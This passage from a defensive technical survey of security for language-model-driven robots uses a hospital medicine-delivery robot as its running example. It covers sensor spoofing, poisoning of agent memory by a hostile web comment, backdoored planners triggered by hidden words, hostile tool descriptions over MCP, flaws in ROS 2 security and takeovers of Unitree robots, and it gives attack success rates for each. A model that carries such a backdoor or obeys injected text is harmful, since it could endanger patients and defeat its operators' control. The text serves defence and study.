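The robot needs other evidence about the same fact to catch a false reading from a genuine sensor. Suppose each slot on the pharmacy shelf holds one patient's medicine, and the robot identifies a box by its slot. Patient A's slot is centred 62 cm from the left end of the shelf, and patient B's is centred at 80 cm. The robot is looking at patient B's box, but an attacker has caused the camera to place it at 62 cm. The depth sensor places it at 80 cm.

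Sensors never agree exactly, so the robot has to compare the difference with their normal errors. If these have standard deviations of 2.0 cm for the camera and 1.5 cm for the depth sensor, and are independent, then

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} = \frac{|62 - 80|}{\sqrt{2.0^2 + 1.5^2}} = \frac{18}{2.5} = 7.2$$

With normally distributed errors, sensors that are working correctly would differ by more than 3 of these units in only about 3 of 1,000 comparisons. A difference of 7.2 means that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The robot shouldn't average the readings, because an average weighted by accuracy would put the box at 73.5 cm, where neither sensor detected it.

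A threshold of 3 lets an attacker shift the camera's reading by up to about 7.5 cm. A shift that large could make a box at the centre of its slot appear to be in the next one if the slots are 12 cm wide, but not if they are 18 cm wide. The hospital should therefore base the threshold on the smallest error that could cause harm.

Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, apply the same idea to VLAs. They defend against printed patterns that confuse a model about where the robot's own arm is. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the camera's calibration, their software calculates which parts of the image should show the arm. It then measures how far the model's visual features place the arm from there:

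$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k \min_{j \in R} \lVert p_k - p_j \rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the evidence for the arm that comes from image patch $k$, $p_k$ is the position of that patch, and $R$ is the set of patches where the arm should be. If $D$ is too large, the software hides the suspicious patches from the model.

On a real arm, the VLA completed 19 of 20 trials without an attack and 5 of 20 with a printed pattern in view. With the defence, the software detected the attack in all 20 trials and the arm completed 16. In simulation, patterns designed to evade the check either failed to evade it or lost most of their effect. Wang and colleagues warn that an attack could still change how the model sees objects without affecting how it sees the arm. Their check would not detect that the robot had mistaken one medicine box for another.

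### When both sensors share a fault

Two sensors can agree and both be wrong. In the pharmacy, the camera and the depth sensor measure the box's position relative to the robot. To find its position on the shelf, the software adds the robot's own estimated position to each measurement. Let $x$ be the true position of the box, $b$ an error in the robot's estimate of its own position, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the sensors' ordinary errors. Then

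$$x_1 = x + b + e_1, \qquad x_2 = x + b + e_2, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = e_1 - e_2$$

The error $b$ cancels out when the two readings are compared. If $b$ is −18 cm and the sensors' own errors are +0.5 and −0.5 cm, the sensors put patient B's box at 62.5 and 61.5 cm. $z$ is only 0.4, and the robot concludes that the box is patient A's. The arm can still reach the box because it uses the box's position relative to the robot, so no failure during execution reveals the mistake.

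An attacker may be able to cause this kind of error from outside. Robots often estimate their own position by matching lidar scans to a map. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disrupted this process with a laser, even in indoor spaces with many distinctive features. An attack on the lidar could therefore corrupt positions that seem to come from the camera and the depth sensor.

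Before counting two readings as independent, the hospital should trace each one back to the hardware and look for anything they share, such as a calibration file, a clock, a position estimate or a program that rewrites both. This is a practical reason to record the provenance of every entry in the world state. Programs that verify plans have the same problem, because they may approve the planner's mistake if they read the same false world state.

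### Checks over time and against physics

The robot can also compare a reading with earlier ones. An object that moves no faster than $v$ should satisfy

$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| \le v\,\Delta t + \epsilon$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between readings and $\epsilon$ allows for sensor error. A box on a shelf should not move 18 cm in a tenth of a second if nobody is near it. This check misses a false position that was there from the first reading, and an attacker can stay within the limit by shifting the position slowly.

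Comparing the position with the robot's own movement makes slow shifts harder to hide. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that estimates movement from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and compares it with the lidar's estimate. They report that it accurately detects their attack. Inertial estimates gradually drift, so they can't replace a map for long. Attackers can also disturb the sensors with vibration or resonant sound, according to a vulnerability survey by Xing, Li and colleagues (2025).

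Other readings are physically implausible. In one *RIPA* attack, all 360 lidar readings were exactly 0.3 metres. Obstacles in a real room would hardly ever form a perfect circle around a robot, so a simple program could reject that scan. The program would probably accept the scan from the attack with a single false obstacle in front of the robot.

All these checks raise false alarms. *Seeing is Deceiving* notes that a camera may miss a real object in poor light or behind an obstruction, and the mismatch looks the same as one caused by a false lidar object. A car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree is easy for an attacker to stop. The medicine robot moves slowly, so it can treat the obstacle as real while it looks from another angle. If two sensors disagree about a box, the robot should leave it on the shelf until it has better evidence.

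An attacker can also change the scene itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an attack on robots that rely on landmarks staying in place. In the pharmacy, someone could move patient B's box into patient A's slot. Every sensor would report the box's position correctly, and every check in this section would pass. To catch the error, the robot would need to scan the barcode on the box and compare it with the nurse's order.

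## Memory, retrieved documents and tool results

A false line in memory can come back weeks later, when the robot's sensors have nothing to compare it with, while one in the world state may last only until the next scan of the scene. The survey by Liu and colleagues groups memory with worked examples, past conversations, retrieved documents, tool results and saved plans. The planner reads all of these alongside the current order, though they are not part of it.

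### How old text returns to the planner

A language model keeps nothing from one task to the next unless other software stores it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe that software with two operations:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the full record of task $t$, including tool results, and $U$ writes it into the memory $M_t$. When a request $x_t$ arrives, $\rho$ searches the memory left by earlier tasks and returns the entries $c_t$. The software then places these entries beside the request in the planner's context.

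In many systems, $U$ uses a language model to summarise the record or extract facts from it, and items tend to lose their sources in this step. A manual can lose its source too, because retrieval software usually cuts documents into passages. The planner may then receive a paragraph about the lift without the title page that gave the manual's author and version.

Memory can help robots navigate. *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026) reports that one memory design gave a robot in a simulated house a navigation success rate of 58.3%, compared with 10.0% for an earlier design. *Meta-Memory* (2025) describes a real wheeled robot that uses stored observations to turn a question into map coordinates, then plans the shortest path there. A false entry in memory could therefore become the robot's destination after very few intermediate steps.

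### A false note in the hospital

Suppose that on Monday the robot takes linen to Ward 4 and opens the ward's web page to check the visiting hours. A stranger has posted a comment on the page claiming that the ward receives medicines at a side hatch after six o'clock. The robot delivers the linen correctly, and nobody notices anything wrong.

The memory software then summarises the task and saves a note that Ward 4 takes medicines at the side hatch in the evening. The note leaves out the web page, the comment box and the stranger.

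On Thursday evening, a nurse orders medicine for Ward 4. The search finds the note because it concerns the same ward and kind of delivery. The order names the ward but no drop-off point, so the planner takes one from the note, and the robot leaves the medicine at the hatch. Chepuri and Srivastava's rule against filling gaps from untrusted text would help only if the note were still labeled as untrusted.

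The robot now saves a second note, recording that it delivered medicine to the hatch and completed the task. This note is accurate, and the robot really is its source. If staff later delete Monday's note, Thursday's will still suggest delivering to the hatch.

### Tests on software agents

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a memory poisoning attack into three stages, all of which must succeed: the memory stores the attacker's information, a later search returns it, and the planner acts on it.

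Yang and colleagues measured all three in software agents that did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They did not test robots. In each run, they added hostile text once, to a tool result in the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table shows 93 runs for each of five memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. The last column gives the result after another model refined the hostile text for that memory system.

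| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that followed it | Later tasks that followed the refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

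Four of the systems stored the text in some form almost every time, so most of the differences between them came from the later stages. In one run with Graphiti, the memory held the hostile text word for word, but the search returned only short facts about relations between things, and these did not include the text. Refining the text helped the attack most with Letta. The share of tasks in which the agent retrieved the text rose only from 64.88% to 72.21%, but the share of those tasks in which it followed the text rose from 23.59% to 64.06%.

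Testing only the first task would have missed much of this. With Graphiti and the refined text, the agent did what the attacker wanted during the first task in 4.30% of runs, but did so at least once afterwards in 30.11%. A hospital that checks a robot only on the day it reads a hostile page could approve one that misbehaves the following week.

These runs started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In longer runs that mixed the four kinds of work, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into the memory. The agent followed the hostile text in 5.32% of later tasks with Memora and in none with Letta, but 45.16% of the Memora runs had at least one affected task. Letta went from the worst result in one setting to the best in another, so the table alone is a poor basis for choosing a memory product. GPT-5.6-Luna judged whether the memories contained the hostile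 text, which adds some uncertainty to the storage and retrieval rates.

Other software tests support the same conclusion. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% for six classes of memory attack on two agents, and the rate was higher when an agent read and wrote memory more freely. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. *MemoryGraft* (2025) planted false records of past experience that changed an agent's behaviour without a trigger phrase. Storing only important facts filters out some crude attacks, but *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to pass that filter.

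Comparing success rates across studies requires care because some count only the last stage of an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study that measured writing to memory and later use separately. If an attack gets into memory 50% of the time and works in 60% of those cases, its overall success rate is 30%.

### How much of this applies to robots

There is much less evidence on robots. AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024, had three targets, including an autonomous-driving agent. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with as few as two poisoned entries. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that poisoned memory could make a robot repeat an unsafe action, but presents this as a possibility, not a measured result.

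In *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a sticker with a misleading word caused a simulated household robot's vision software to mislabel an object, and the robot wrote the false label into its map of the room. In several trials, the robot explored elsewhere for a few seconds, then returned to pick up the wrong object without checking the label again. The trials did not test whether the label would carry over to another task.

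Damaged memories seem to do less harm than false ones, at least in navigation. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred the stored images of several navigation models and found that success fell little until about half of the images were blurred. A blurred image gives the model less information but doesn't direct the robot to any particular place.

### Poisoned examples

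Developers often show a planner a few worked examples, each with an order and the program that carries it out. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that these examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The poisoned examples taught the planner to call a harmless-sounding function whenever an order contained a common word such as "slowly". The function then made the robot misbehave if its camera detected a particular object. The robot mostly worked as usual unless both the word and the object were present.

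The planner was GPT-3.5-turbo, so the attack's success rates are now mainly of historical interest. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases on ProgPrompt and 83.3% on VoxPoser. On JetBot, a small real vehicle, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs in three driving tasks, with 20 runs each. JetBot also failed in 20% to 25% of runs when the object was absent, so ordinary driving errors may explain some of the successes. The evidence is clearer for a full-size autonomous vehicle, which hit cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the object present and stopped correctly whenever the object was absent.

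For the attack to work, someone must install the function as well as supply the bad examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that the installation could happen during a software update. This step makes the attack partly a supply-chain problem and gives the hospital a second place to block it.

Reviewing the planner's programs was of little use on its own. Five Python developers examined 20 poisoned programs from an image-reasoning task and found none suspicious, because the harmful code was inside the function, which they could not see. When they could read that code too, they caught 65%, after an average of 15.4 minutes each. Adding up to eight clean examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 95.2% to 80.6%. On JetBot, a separate program that stopped the vehicle when its driving looked risky cut the rate from 95% to 25% in 20 tests, but it also made normal driving somewhat worse.

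A hospital should treat worked examples like program code. Only engineers should be able to change them, and a reviewer should read every function the examples call. The robot should never automatically add its own past tasks to the examples, because a poisoned memory could then become one of them.

### Documents, web pages and CrossInject

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* describes CrossInject, an attack that combines hostile text in a document or web page with a subtly altered image and an altered user command. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested it on two software agents, one that wrote recipes and one that wrote poems. The agents did the attacker's unrelated task in 25.3% to 97.0% of cases with a document and 8.3% to 84.0% with a web page, depending on the agent, the model and the task. CrossInject is sometimes cited as evidence that a hostile document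 can control a robot, but neither agent controlled a robot, and an attacker who can also change the image and the command has far more access than a stranger who can only post a comment.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a small real vehicle with Qwen2-VL as its planner. The vehicle disobeyed a stop sign in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 when they gave only a plain malicious instruction. In this test, however, the instruction arrived as a user command instead of in a document because, they explain, physical agents typically lack connections to outside data. The result is therefore evidence about direct injection combined with an altered sign, and does not show how often a document could redirect a robot.

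### Controls on memory

The hospital can add controls at each stage the note passes through. Yang and colleagues leave defences to future work, so their benchmark doesn't measure how much any of these controls would help. The case for them rests mostly on where the attacks succeed.

The earliest control limits who may write to the robot's memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier system for managing memory addressed only usefulness, not poisoning. The stranger's comment would pass a usefulness test, since a delivery robot needs to remember drop-off points. The hospital should instead decide whether to save a note by its source and type. For example, the robot could record from its own sensors that a door sticks, but only ward staff could record where medicines go. Anything the model reads can influence what it saves, even when direct writes are blocked, so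 the program that saves notes should check each one against the sources the robot used during the task.

New notes should then go into quarantine, a separate store that the planner cannot use for decisions. A note about a sticking door could leave quarantine after the robot's sensors find the same fault on another day. A note about a drop-off point would need approval from the ward. Seeing the same web comment twice should not count as confirmation. Quarantine slows the robot's learning. The hospital should keep these approvals as rare as other confirmation requests.

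A note's authority record has to survive summarising. Ordinary software can copy the labels from the inputs and apply the earlier rule for blended text, which gives the summary only the authority of its least trusted part. Thursday's note needs two pieces of provenance: the robot made the delivery, and it chose the hatch because of Monday's note. (The section on planner design covers formal rules for passing labels along.)

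Each note also needs an expiry date that suits its subject. A note about a blocked corridor might expire after an hour, and one about a sticking door after a month. The expiry date should be set from the time of the original observation. If every rewrite reset it, the robot could extend the life of a false note each time it used the note. Age alone offers limited protection, since with Letta the refined text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after it entered the memory.

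When the planner needs a memory, the software should check each note's authority before its relevance. Both *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* and *MemoryGraft* identify the lack of origin checks at this stage as a weakness. For a medicine delivery, the software should search only notes that are allowed to set a drop-off point, then compare the result with the hospital's map. If no such note exists, the robot should ask the nurse. This check would have stopped Thursday's delivery even if every earlier control had failed.

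Rollback removes a bad note and everything that came from it. The software needs a list of the entries each note depended on, which we can call its parents. Starting with the bad entry $e$, it repeatedly adds any note with a parent already in the set:

$$B_0 = \{e\}, \qquad B_{k+1} = B_k \cup \{m : \text{parents}(m) \cap B_k \neq \varnothing\}$$

It stops when the set no longer grows. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a study of linked memories in groups of agents, stores this kind of parent record with each item, along with the item's scope, provenance and status.

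It is hard to decide which notes count as parents. A language model can't reliably identify which notes influenced it, so the cautious choice is to count every note it retrieved. But A-MEM retrieved the hostile text in about 90% of later tasks, so a rollback under this rule would discard the notes from nearly all of them. Counting only notes that visibly affected the plan would save more of the memory but might miss some descendants. This is a real risk because, with the refined text in A-MEM, 62.84% of the tasks that retrieved hostile material retrieved some from entries the system had written or changed after the original attack.

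Deletion may also be incomplete. According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), the databases that often hold such memories first mark an entry as deleted, and removing it requires a resource-intensive clean-up. The hospital should also check backups, saved plans and any memory shared with other robots (see the section on messages between robots). Rolling back the memory cannot retrieve the medicine from the hatch, so the log should list every delivery that used the note.

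### What a genuine tool can still pass on

A tool is an outside function or service that the planner can call, such as a building map. The hospital has to judge separately the tool's identity, its description and the content it returns. A valid signature can show that a reply came from the real map service, but it doesn't verify a room label that a visitor typed into the map's public feedback form.

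*MCPSecBench* (2025) sets separate requirements for a tool and its output. The tool must be a trusted function with a valid signature, and the output must be harmless in the context of the request. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adds that the user's goal and the system's policy, never a tool's reply alone, should authorise an action.

The simplest protection is to require tool replies to follow a fixed format with no free text. The lift tool can return a lift number, a time and one of three states: working, full or out of service. A program can reject any other reply. This format leaves no room for an instruction, but the state can still be false, so the checks on false facts remain necessary. When a tool must return prose, as a search of equipment manuals does, the text should have the authority of whoever wrote it.

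### The Model Context Protocol

Many tools now connect to language models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A host program containing the model connects to servers that each offer data or functions. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) applies MCP to manufacturing, where a model can discover and call a robot cell's functions without custom integration. A related interface, *Robot Context Protocol (RCP)* (2025), gives language-model agents access to a robot's sensor topics, settings and actions.

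This convenience depends on tool descriptions written in ordinary language. When the host connects to the server, it loads each tool's name and description into the model's context (*MCPTox*, 2025). A hostile description can therefore influence the planner before it calls any tool, and even if it never calls the tool described. *MCPTox* tested such descriptions with tools from 45 real servers, and the most vulnerable model followed them in over 72% of cases. The tests used 2025 software agents, so they show a risk that robots may share but don't estimate how often such attacks would succeed on robots.

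*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists the protocol's security principles, which the host has to enforce. They include treating tool descriptions as untrusted and asking the user before an action. Asking works when the user is at a screen, but a robot may call a tool in a corridor with nobody watching. The hospital should approve each tool in advance, write its own short description for the planner and block the tool if the server's version changes. Approving a server once is not enough, because an update can change what it does. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an MCP server that, after an update, began secretly copying every email it handled to an attacker.

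The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that MCP servers can also supply ready-made prompts. A prompt is meant to instruct the model, so a hospital that accepts one from an outside server lets that server write part of its robot's instructions. It would be safer to turn this feature off for every server the hospital doesn't run itself.

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* warns that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can be too slow for systems with strict timing limits. A robot's planner can wait two seconds for data on which lift is working, but the signal that stops the wheels should never depend on an MCP call.

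## Robot middleware, cloud services and third-party models

Most messages between the medicine robot's parts pass through its middleware, and its planner may run on a server in another country. Cryptography can protect messages on both routes against forgery, alteration and replay, but it can't show that the key holder's software was trustworthy when it signed them.

### How ROS 2 components exchange messages

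A ROS 2 robot runs many separate programs, called nodes. A node publishes messages to a named channel, or topic, and every node that subscribes to that topic receives them. For example, the lidar driver publishes distances to one topic, and the program that describes the scene to the planner subscribes to it. ROS 2 delivers messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial communication standard.

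By default, these messages travel unencrypted, as Deng, Xu and colleagues explain in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022). They also don't include the publisher's identity, so a subscriber knows the topic but not the sender. This is why Dorzhiev's false lidar readings could reach the planner from a program unrelated to the lidar.

### What SROS2 adds

SROS2 is a set of tools that turns on the security features of DDS. The robot's owner creates a certificate authority, a signing key that all the nodes trust, and uses it to issue each node a certificate that ties the node's name to its key. The owner also signs a governance file, which sets rules for the whole network, such as whether outsiders may join. Each node also gets a signed permission file that lists the topics it may publish or subscribe to. DDS then checks these files and encrypts the traffic.

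For the medicine robot, the permissions might include these:

| Topic | May publish | May subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | The program that checks nurses' logins | The planner |
| Lidar distances | The lidar driver | The scene-description program and the motion controller |
| Proposed plans | The planner | The program that checks plans |
| Wheel commands | The motion controller | The wheel driver |

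With these permissions, the planner can't send a command to the wheels, whatever text it has read. Each topic has only one permitted publisher, so the receiving software can fill in the source field of the authority record from the topic name. This works only if the nodes have separate identities. ROS 2 can combine nodes that share the same settings into one DDS participant, so the hospital should give the planner and the motion controller different settings.

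Many robots run without these protections. *SROS2* (2022), written by the tool's developers, acknowledges that securing a ROS system is slow and demanding work. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that teams skip SROS2 because of the effort of configuring it. It also cites a count of 643 DDS services in 34 countries that anyone on the internet could reach, but DDS is also common outside robotics, so this isn't a count of exposed robots. The hospital should also check that ROS 2 is in strict mode, because in permissive mode a node that can't find its security files starts without protection instead of failing to start.

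### Old permissions and faulty checks

Deng and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one robot in a fleet and so has a valid certificate. They found that SROS2 did not cancel an old permission file when the owner issued a new one. The attacker could reload a saved copy of the old file, and its signature would still pass the check. A node that did not restart also kept its old permissions, because DDS read the file only at startup.

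In a simulated airport, a malicious cleaning robot collected permissions from each area it had worked in, then closed automatic doors on the other robots. A medicine robot could similarly keep access to an isolation ward's doors long after its last delivery there. In a simulated clinic, the default settings revealed which nodes exchanged messages, and the attacker used this to infer where other robots were and what they were doing.

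The ROS 2 maintainers responded with instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but had no complete automatic solution at the time. Newer releases have since replaced the ones studied, so the hospital should test whether its version still accepts an old permission file. Giving these files short lifetimes would limit the damage either way.

The software that checks the files can be faulty too. Some DDS products verify permission documents incorrectly, which could let an attacker with a valid certificate take full control of the protected network, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Sharing a ROS 2 system between several organisations adds ways to gain privileges or leak information, as Xia, Gao and Shi show in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*.

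### False data with a valid signature

SROS2 protects a message only after a node hands it over for sending. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, altered messages just before that point on a computer that controlled a real Franka robot arm. Their software replaced the commands to the arm, making the arm do something unauthorised. It also replaced the camera images and joint readings with ones from a simulator in which the arm was doing its assigned job. SROS2 then authenticated and encrypted the false data as usual.

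In all 200 runs of a pick-and-place task, 100 with SROS2 and 100 without it, the arm did the attacker's task while the operator's display showed the assigned one. The display could not detect attacks, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence of how the attack would perform against better monitoring. However, the attack also succeeded 87% of the time against an AI-based detector.

The attacker needed only a malicious package that the victim had installed, not administrator rights or SROS2 keys. Such packages could spread easily. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ready-made ROS software images and found that the roughly 4,400 outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million downloads, about a tenth of the total. They don't claim that any of these images are malicious.

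DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) pointed out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* that DDS security assumes the operating system is secure and does not keep checking whether anyone has altered the software.

The hospital can reduce this risk by installing only packages it has reviewed and by running the programs that sign sensor data separately from all other software. A camera that signs images in its own hardware would be better, because a malicious package on the main computer could not forge its signature. Shen and colleagues also assumed that nobody had an independent view of the arm. A fixed camera in the pharmacy, on its own network, would have shown what the arm was actually doing.

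### One request to a cloud model

Suppose the robot sends the nurse's order, the world state and a camera image to a cloud model and asks for a plan. The request crosses the hospital's Wi-Fi and the internet, and may pass through the robot manufacturer's server before reaching the company that runs the model. That company's software adds standing instructions and passes everything to the model. The plan returns by the same route.

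An attacker on the Wi-Fi could try to impersonate the service. The manufacturer's server could change the order or the plan, or send the request to a cheaper model. The model company could replace the model with a new version under the same name. Each protection covers only part of this route:

| Protection | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transport encryption (TLS) with a checked server certificate | The robot is connected to the named server, and nobody can read or alter the traffic between them unnoticed | What that server does with the request, and which model answers |
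| Device certificate on the robot | The request came from a holder of this robot's key | Whether the robot's software is intact and the order is genuine |
| Signed response | The signer issued this plan in reply to this request | Whether the plan is correct or safe |
| Attestation of the server | The server's hardware vouches for the software and model files that it measured | Whether those files contain a flaw or hidden behaviour, or have changed since |

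If the manufacturer's server relays the request, the robot's encrypted connection ends there and a new one begins. A signature from the model company can survive the relay, but only if it covers enough. Let $q$ be the request as the robot sent it, $r$ the response, $m$ the exact model version, $n$ a single-use number from the robot and $t$ an expiry time. The company could sign

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(q),\, H(r),\, m,\, n,\, t\big)$$

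where $k$ is its private key and $H$ computes a short fingerprint of a text. If the signature left out $H(q)$, the manufacturer's server could attach a genuine plan for one ward to a request about another. The robot should compare $H(q)$ with its own copy of the request, which would reveal any change on the way out. The version $m$ should cover the standing instructions and any added components as well as the main model, because they also affect the plan.

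If the provider offers only the first two protections, the hospital can still ask it to keep the model version fixed and announce changes, so that the hospital can repeat its tests before an update. These measures don't give the plan more authority, so it is still only a suggestion under the hospital's table.

### When the link fails

Designers need to decide in advance what the robot will do without the cloud. It can usually finish the current step if its own sensors and motion controller can do so safely, then wait at the side of the corridor. It can also continue a plan it has already received and checked, as long as the order is still in force. It should not start a new task that needs the cloud model. If the link doesn't return before the order expires, the robot follows the fallback specified in the order.

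A late response can be as dangerous as a missing one. If a plan arrives forty seconds after the request, somebody may have moved a bed into the corridor. The robot should therefore discard any response based on an outdated world state and ask again.

An attacker can cut the robot's link to the cloud, perhaps with a radio jammer, so losing the link must not relax any check. If the certificate check fails, the robot must not retry without encryption. If it switches to a smaller onboard model, that model should have no more permissions than the cloud model, and its plans should go through the same checks. Some checks also depend on the network. A robot that has been offline for a day may not know that the hospital has revoked a certificate. It's therefore better to use certificates that expire after a few hours of operation than to rely on a revocation list, though the robot then also needs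 a trustworthy clock.

Wheel control and the obstacle stop must run on the robot itself. This matters even more for legged robots, which have to correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. Sabouri writes that a 50-millisecond communication delay, which would barely affect a wheeled robot, can make a remotely operated four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs and fall. Switching off such a robot's motors when the link fails could injure someone below it.

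### Weaknesses in robots on sale

The best-documented cases concern Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of four-legged and humanoid robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an attacker within radio range complete control of the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 models. The robots encrypted and checked the setup messages using keys built into their software. Makris had already published those keys, and anyone who had them could pass as an authorised user.

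The researchers warned that an infected robot could find others nearby and take them over without human help. They had contacted Unitree in May and said the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Sabouri notes that Unitree's robots have had credentials that worked across the whole fleet, while Boston Dynamics' Spot uses a separate key for each device. Separate keys would have prevented one leaked key from opening all of Unitree's robots. Sabouri also describes CloudSail, a service that kept Unitree robots continuously connected to the manufacturer's servers, possibly without their owners' knowledge.

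In an abstract for the Chaos Computer Club's 2025 congress, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported that a flaw in the cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also took control through prompt injection into the robot's built-in AI agent, so an attack on the language model can give an attacker control of the robot's whole computer.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records two more cases. *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) reports that some versions of the Go2's software had no DDS authentication or authorisation on a topic that accepts programs. SROS2 is meant to close this kind of gap. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw in how Unitree packages its software updates. As of February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all Unitree products, but there was no publicly known way to install a malicious update without the owner noticing.

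In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take complete control of the G1 EDU, one from the same network and one over Bluetooth. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) that the first combined several weaknesses, including an unauthenticated connection into the robot's middleware. Laflamme also found that Unitree's cloud service identified the account requesting a robot's encryption key but did not check that the account owned the robot before returning the key.

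Unitree added the ownership check within about two months of Laflamme's report, and he described working with the company as close to ideal. He had tested the spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, so nobody knows how far it would get in a warehouse. As of August 28, 2026, no Unitree guidance confirmed which software version fixed either flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*.

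This record doesn't show that Unitree's competitors are safer. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. A hospital buying any robot should ask whether each unit has its own keys, how the robot verifies updates, and which servers it contacts. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches recommended that Unitree owners use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off.

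### A planner with hidden triggers

Even if all the protections described so far work, the model itself could follow an attacker's plan. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built a planner that behaves normally until a trigger word appears in the task (*MuTRAP*, 2025, presented at the IROS robotics conference in 2026).

Robots often use a general model on a central server and a small add-on that adapts it to their work. In MuTRAP, the add-on is a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers that the software places in front of the task description. The attacker trains this soft prompt or supplies poisoned training data for it, and leaves the central model unchanged, although Popular Science describes the danger as a compromised third-party language model. Attestation of the central model alone would therefore not detect the attack.

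The researchers first searched for trigger words that would reliably produce the harmful plan. They then added these words to some training examples and trained the soft prompt on normal and poisoned examples together. To carry out the attack, someone still has to get a trigger word into the robot's task text.

They tested seven open models, from GPT2-Large to DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, on household tasks with two trigger words. The attack success rate was 97.3% to 100%, and the accuracy on tasks without a trigger was 99.4% to 100%. Here, accuracy only means that the plans contained no harmful steps. The success rate gives partial credit:

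$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\text{step } j \text{ appears in plan } i]$$

The attack has three harmful steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut a hand). A plan that contains only the first two scores two-thirds, the highest score an incomplete plan can get, so a rate of 97.3% means that at least 91.9% of the plans contained all three steps. The attack is still very reliable, but these results cover only planning.

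An ordinary acceptance test would probably miss the backdoor. In a simulator, all five models tested had a slightly higher average success rate on six normal tasks after the attack. Llama-2-7B's average, for example, rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more, in both directions. Llama-2-7B's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for working at a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. A careful buyer might find changes this large suspicious, but they could also come from ordinary variation in training.

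Using several triggers makes the attack harder to detect, because many existing defences look for one dominant trigger, but it can also let unrelated words set off the harmful plan. This happened in up to 71.6% of tests with ten triggers chosen by hand, and in 2.5% with optimised triggers. If the 2.5% rate held for independent tests with random words, 200 tests would have a 99% chance of setting off the plan at least once. A buyer could run these tests with little effort, though a backdoor with fewer triggers might be harder to set off.

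Al Nahian and colleagues also ran the attacked planner on a real robot arm mounted on a mobile base, and the arm moved a toy knife to a toy hand. They don't report how many trials they ran, and their *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* show one run with the trigger and one without. They tested no commercial models and no defences. The same group has since built PROTEA, which checks plans for harmful steps (see the section on checking actions).

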